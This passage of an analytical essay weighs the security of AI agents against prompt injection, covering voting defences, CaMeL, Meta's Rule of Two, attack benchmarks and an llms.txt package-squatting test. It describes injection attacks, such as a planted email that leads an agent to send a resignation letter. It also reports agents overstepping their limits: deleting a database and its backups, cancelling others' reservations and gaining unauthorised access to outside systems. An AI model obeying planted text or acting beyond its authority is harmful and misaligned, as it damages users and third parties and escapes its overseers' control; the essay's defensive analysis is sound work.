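Raghavan and Schneier also write that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A reader of Schneier's blog objected that shops and hospitals are fairly reliable although they depend on fallible people. Engineering also has counterexamples to the quoted claim. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to make a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail, by duplicating the parts and taking a majority vote. If each of three parts fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two fail at once only about 0.03% of the time. The method works even if the parts that count the votes sometimes fail, as long as failures are rare enough. An audience member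 at RSAC reminded Schneier of a related technique, in which some mainframe computers run each instruction two or three times at once to catch errors.

Majority voting among models assumes that they fail independently, and an adversary breaks that assumption. Three copies of a model that read the same planted sentence will probably all follow it or all ignore it, so a vote among them adds little protection. Different models would fail together less often, but an attacker can keep rewriting the sentence until it works on most of them. Voting can then make matters worse, because a sentence that works on each of three models 90% of the time works on a majority of them about 97% of the time, even if the models fail independently.

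So the essay's general statement is wrong, but adding more language models is a weak defense against attackers. Making some other part of the system reliable is a better one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats an app, and enforcing the rules outside the model.

### How firm the claim is

Schneier's statements about prompt injection have varied in strength. In August 2025 he discussed a demonstration in which hidden text in a shared document made ChatGPT act against the user who had asked for a summary. He wrote in Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". In October he and Raghavan wrote that the problem "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". In their drive-through essay the following January,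 they called it "an unsolvable problem", but wrote in the next paragraph that "we honestly don't know" whether anyone can build a model that takes commands and untrusted input through the same channel and is immune to prompt injection.

The statements are consistent if "unsolvable" applies only to current models. The drive-through essay supports this reading, since it calls general safeguards impossible "with today's LLMs" and says that resistance will require fundamental advances in AI science. Without that qualification, Schneier and Raghavan would be claiming more than they know. Little ordinary software meets the standard in the August statement either, because almost any large program has flaws that an attacker could exploit. The statement is a good reason not to rely on a model's resistance to attack, but it doesn't establish how much harm a particular agent would do.

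Schneier and Raghavan's practical advice is more modest than "unsolvable" suggests. They would train a drive-through agent narrowly on the language of ordering food and have it pass everything else to a manager. This is the secure and fast option in the trilemma, and it resembles Whittaker's email-only agent. This design requires an available manager, and customers with unusual requests have to wait.

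### Schneier's later work

During 2026 Schneier put more emphasis on what happens after an injection succeeds. In February, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treated prompt injection as the first of seven steps in an attack and advised defenders to assume it will succeed and to block the later steps.

He also kept looking for a more fundamental remedy, which he calls "integrous" AI, from an obsolete adjective meaning "having integrity". At RSAC he called for a hard separation between content and commands, and said that without integrity "no company should let AI access its sensitive data". Taken literally, that would rule out most workplace agents, and it is a firmer position on deployment than the advice about the drive-through.

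*Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2025), which Schneier cites when he writes about integrous AI, proposes another part of the remedy. People would keep their personal data in stores they control, separate from the AI systems that use it, so they could see and correct what an assistant relies on. Inrupt, where Schneier works, makes software for this purpose, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal. Such stores could help with inaccurate records, but an agent would still have to read websites and email written by strangers.

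By the autumn Schneier was writing more about harm from agents that nobody had attacked. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. On his blog, Schneier on Security, Schneier also pointed to a test by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet.

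Schneier has not settled on which danger matters most. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, an essay adapted from an August talk and published in November, Schneier (2026) ranks attacks on AI systems below both people's use of AI for hacking and hacking that an AI does unprompted. He thought AI hacking of laws and financial rules would be worse if it were inadvertent, because people might never notice. Yet in September, in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) wrote that he was much more worried about human hackers equipped with AI than about AI acting on its own. He also criticised news reports that described agents as "going rogue", since the phrase shifts responsibility away from the people and companies that gave the instructions. He was still addressing integrity in late October, when he gave a conference talk on integrous AI that Schneier (2026)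 mentioned in *AI Security*.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop the agent from obeying the hotel's hidden line, but it wouldn't have prevented the database deletion, because no outsider had planted anything in that case. Limiting access helps in both cases, because an agent can't delete backups it can't reach or book the wrong hotel if it can't make payments.

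## The case for deploying agents within limits, and what tests show

The companies that sell agents concede much of Schneier and Raghavan's argument. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that nobody is likely ever to solve prompt injection completely, and compared it in this respect to online scams. OpenAI nevertheless continued to offer the agent in its Atlas browser.

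One argument for deploying agents is that they don't have to resist every prompt injection, as long as their benefits outweigh the harm they cause. People still fall for phishing after decades of warnings, but few conclude that offices should give up email. Banks expect some card fraud and keep the losses bearable with spending limits, alerts and refunds. Similarly, an agent's makers can reduce the harm by fixing weaknesses quickly and by putting limits around the model so that a successful injection can't do much damage.

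OpenAI trained a second model to find weaknesses in its agent by attacking it. The attacking model writes an injection, tests it in a simulator, and repeatedly revises it based on how the agent responds. In one attack it found, a planted email contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the resignation. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks that succeed and adjusts its other safeguards. After one update, the agent flagged the planted email to the user, but a spokesperson wouldn't say whether successful injections had measurably fallen, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

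OpenAI also advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to read its requests for confirmation carefully. It warns against prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because such broad instructions make it easier for hidden text to steer the agent. This is a large concession, since open-ended tasks are the main reason to give an agent broad system access. OpenAI gives companies similar advice in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), where it points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

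The comparison with fraud works better for money than for privacy, because a bank can refund a payment but nobody can take back a leaked message.

### Safeguards around the model

Security engineers try to make a system's protection depend on a few components that behave the same way every time. A processor, for example, can block any code stored in certain parts of memory from running. Training a model never to forward payroll files, however, only makes forwarding unlikely. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a guard that correctly refuses 99% of the time still leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. They suspect that provable defences cannot be built on such a guard. Ordinary software outside the model can instead decide which tools the model may use and what data may go where.

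CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a detailed design of this kind. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Priya the train times in Sam's latest message.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program that fetches Sam's message, extracts the times, looks up Priya's address and sends her the times.
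2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. A second model reads Sam's message to extract the times. It has no tools and can only return a value to the program.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Anything the program computes from that value carries the same record.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a set of rules. A rule might allow the email if Priya's address came from the user's contacts, but require the user's approval if the address came from the message.

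If Sam's message contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox, the second model may try to follow it but has no means of sending anything. The planning model never receives the order, so the order can't add a line to the program. CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than the accuracy of what the agent reports. An attacker could still make the second model return the wrong train times, and CaMeL would send them on to Priya.

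Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. AgentDojo tests agents on tasks such as email, banking and travel booking. CaMeL completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence, according to the revised CaMeL paper. The design suits tasks whose steps follow from the request. It works poorly when the request is to do whatever Sam's message asks, because the planner would have to read the message to know the steps.

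Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL also needs tools with clear meanings, such as "send email". Many browser agents work with clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking a particular spot is of little use when the page can change. Another system, ceLLMate, applies its rules to the messages that clicks cause the browser to send to a website. It relies on information from the website's developers, and researchers still need a way to derive the rules automatically from a user's request. The AgentDojo figures are therefore a poor guide to how much this kind of protection would hinder an agent that operates other apps through their screens.

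### The Rule of Two and an email agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the premise that prompt injection is "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". It asks developers to let an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

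An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. A session lasts until the developer clears the text the model is working from.

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam message could tell it to collect private emails and send them to the attacker. A developer can break the chain at any of three points, each with a drawback:

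| Limit on the email agent | Drawback |
|---|---|
| It reads mail only from trusted senders | It ignores strangers' mail, and a trusted friend may forward a planted instruction |
| It has no access to private data | It can't manage a real inbox |
| It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | The user has to check drafts, and may approve them without reading |

The last option is the most practical for an ordinary inbox because the agent can read everything and needs the user's approval only to send a message. A few approvals a day are tolerable, unlike the hundreds of requests in Whittaker's travel example. But the agent still reads the friend's messages, so the rule doesn't answer the privacy objection or replace a developer opt-out.

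Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in its answers. It also accepts that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as a background process that can't keep stopping for approval. For these uses, it is researching other AI systems that could supervise the agent. But if a model approved the agent's actions, the protection would again depend on a component that attackers can fool.

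Both designs involve a trade-off, as the security trilemma predicts. With Meta's rule, the developer removes an ability or the user spends time on approvals. CaMeL can't complete some tasks. But "two out of three" exaggerates the trade-off. Schneier and Raghavan argued that a smart and secure agent must be slow because something has to check everything it reads, whereas CaMeL restricts what the input can affect and doesn't check it for attacks. The loss is small for an errand that the user can specify in advance, but nearly total for an agent meant to act on whatever arrives.

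### How often attacks succeed

Many agents have looser limits than these, so the model's own resistance to attacks still matters. Gray Swan, which runs public contests in attacking AI models, built a benchmark with model developers and UK and US government institutes. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks that had already worked on several models. The attacks are designed to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

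Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results from this benchmark and from a second Gray Swan test limited to coding. In the coding test, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios using earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which are detectors that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

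| Model | Benchmark: success within 1 attempt | Benchmark: success within 15 attempts | Shade: scenarios broken, no probes | Shade: scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

On the benchmark alone, Fable 5.1 looks nearly immune to attack. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and attacks on most other models succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on which model the agent uses.

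The Shade results are much worse because the attacker had practised on the scenarios. Without probes, 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Probes cut that to 2.05%, so a second layer of AI helps, although Schneier and Raghavan are right that it can also fail. More capable models aren't reliably more resistant. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, yet without probes Shade succeeded in only 7 of the 40 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5.

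Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know the exact set-up and risk being detected if they keep trying. That is a fair reason for caution about the raw numbers, but Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences tested.

On the benchmark, agents that operate a screen are more exposed to attack than agents that write code. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it was coding and 0.0% when it called other tools directly. The gap was wider in the results VentureBeat reported in February for Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success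 within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered that chance only to 57.1%. These results don't transfer directly to other companies' models, but Gemini Intelligence also works through the screens of other apps.

Browser results are better. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. For the later Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic tested browser agents with attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Those attacks are easier to resist than attacks tuned to the model under test.

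Rates from different months are also hard to compare because the benchmark changed. The Decoder reported Opus 5's benchmark rate within 15 attempts as 2.0%. By September the rate was 4.8%, but that version of the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Later models have mostly resisted injection attacks as well as their predecessors or better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. Cheaper models are improving too. Pogorelec (2026) reported gains for Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. The figures in the table describe the previous version of Fable, since Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November.

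Progress hasn't been steady, though. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside critique of an earlier Anthropic release, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It also found comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

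### What a low rate means

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the Shade results show how much this matters. With probes on, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt in every scenario had carried that same risk, 200 attempts would have broken about 98% of the scenarios. Shade broke 45%, and the other 22 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker ones. The average overstates the risk for a set-up like the strong scenarios and greatly understates it for one like the weak scenarios, and few users could tell which they have.

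The same dependence makes it easier to attack many people at once, because an email that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool most of the others. By contrast, a bank can usually count on its human customers not all falling for the same scam at the same time.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports evidence from machines inside real companies. Researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies for llms.txt files, which websites publish as guidance for AI systems. On 120 sites, a file pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered.

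The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server when a machine ran them. The first response came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A few dozen more followed from companies of various sizes. The researchers found from the records that coding agents, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes, had been involved in the installations.

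The companies had written these files in good faith, and nobody had planted an instruction in them. The danger would have come when someone else claimed the missing name. This is a problem for Meta's suggestion that a coding agent with access to internal systems should read only material from trusted authors, because these authors were trustworthy. A list of approved packages, enforced outside the model, would have stopped the installations. The test therefore supports limiting agents, but it also shows that some large companies hadn't done so effectively.

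The number of responses is a poor measure of how often agents make this mistake, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and declined to install anything. Human programmers also copy installation commands from official documentation, and the test had no human group for comparison.

Agents have also taken unauthorised actions with no attacker involved, as in the AI Security Institute's test. Nine of the ten runs with such actions involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses on its public models.

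In other tests, the limits failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Limits outside the model are more predictable than the model, but people still have to set them up correctly.

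### Harm, and the cost of caution

The resignation letter and the Gray Swan attacks were tests, and the researchers' packages reached real companies but did no damage. The four intrusions affected real systems, and the agent that wiped a company's database in April destroyed real data, but no outsider had planted an instruction in any of those five cases. Injection may still have caused harm that went unreported, because a victim may never notice that an agent has leaked a message, and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet.

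Attack success rates aren't enough to decide whether the risk is worth taking. They measure how often attacks work once they reach an agent, but losses also depend on how many attacks arrive and what the agent can access. A card company can compare its fraud losses with what its customers spend. A company using agents would need to know its losses from them and the value of their work to make the same comparison.

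Tests give only a crude measure of the benefits lost by limiting agents. CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points on AgentDojo counts all unfinished tasks equally, although failing to book a restaurant matters less than failing to do an afternoon's accounts. Losing the background processes that Meta describes is a further drawback, but Meta doesn't quantify it. Blocking agents altogether can do more immediate harm, as Signal's block on Windows does to people who use screen readers.
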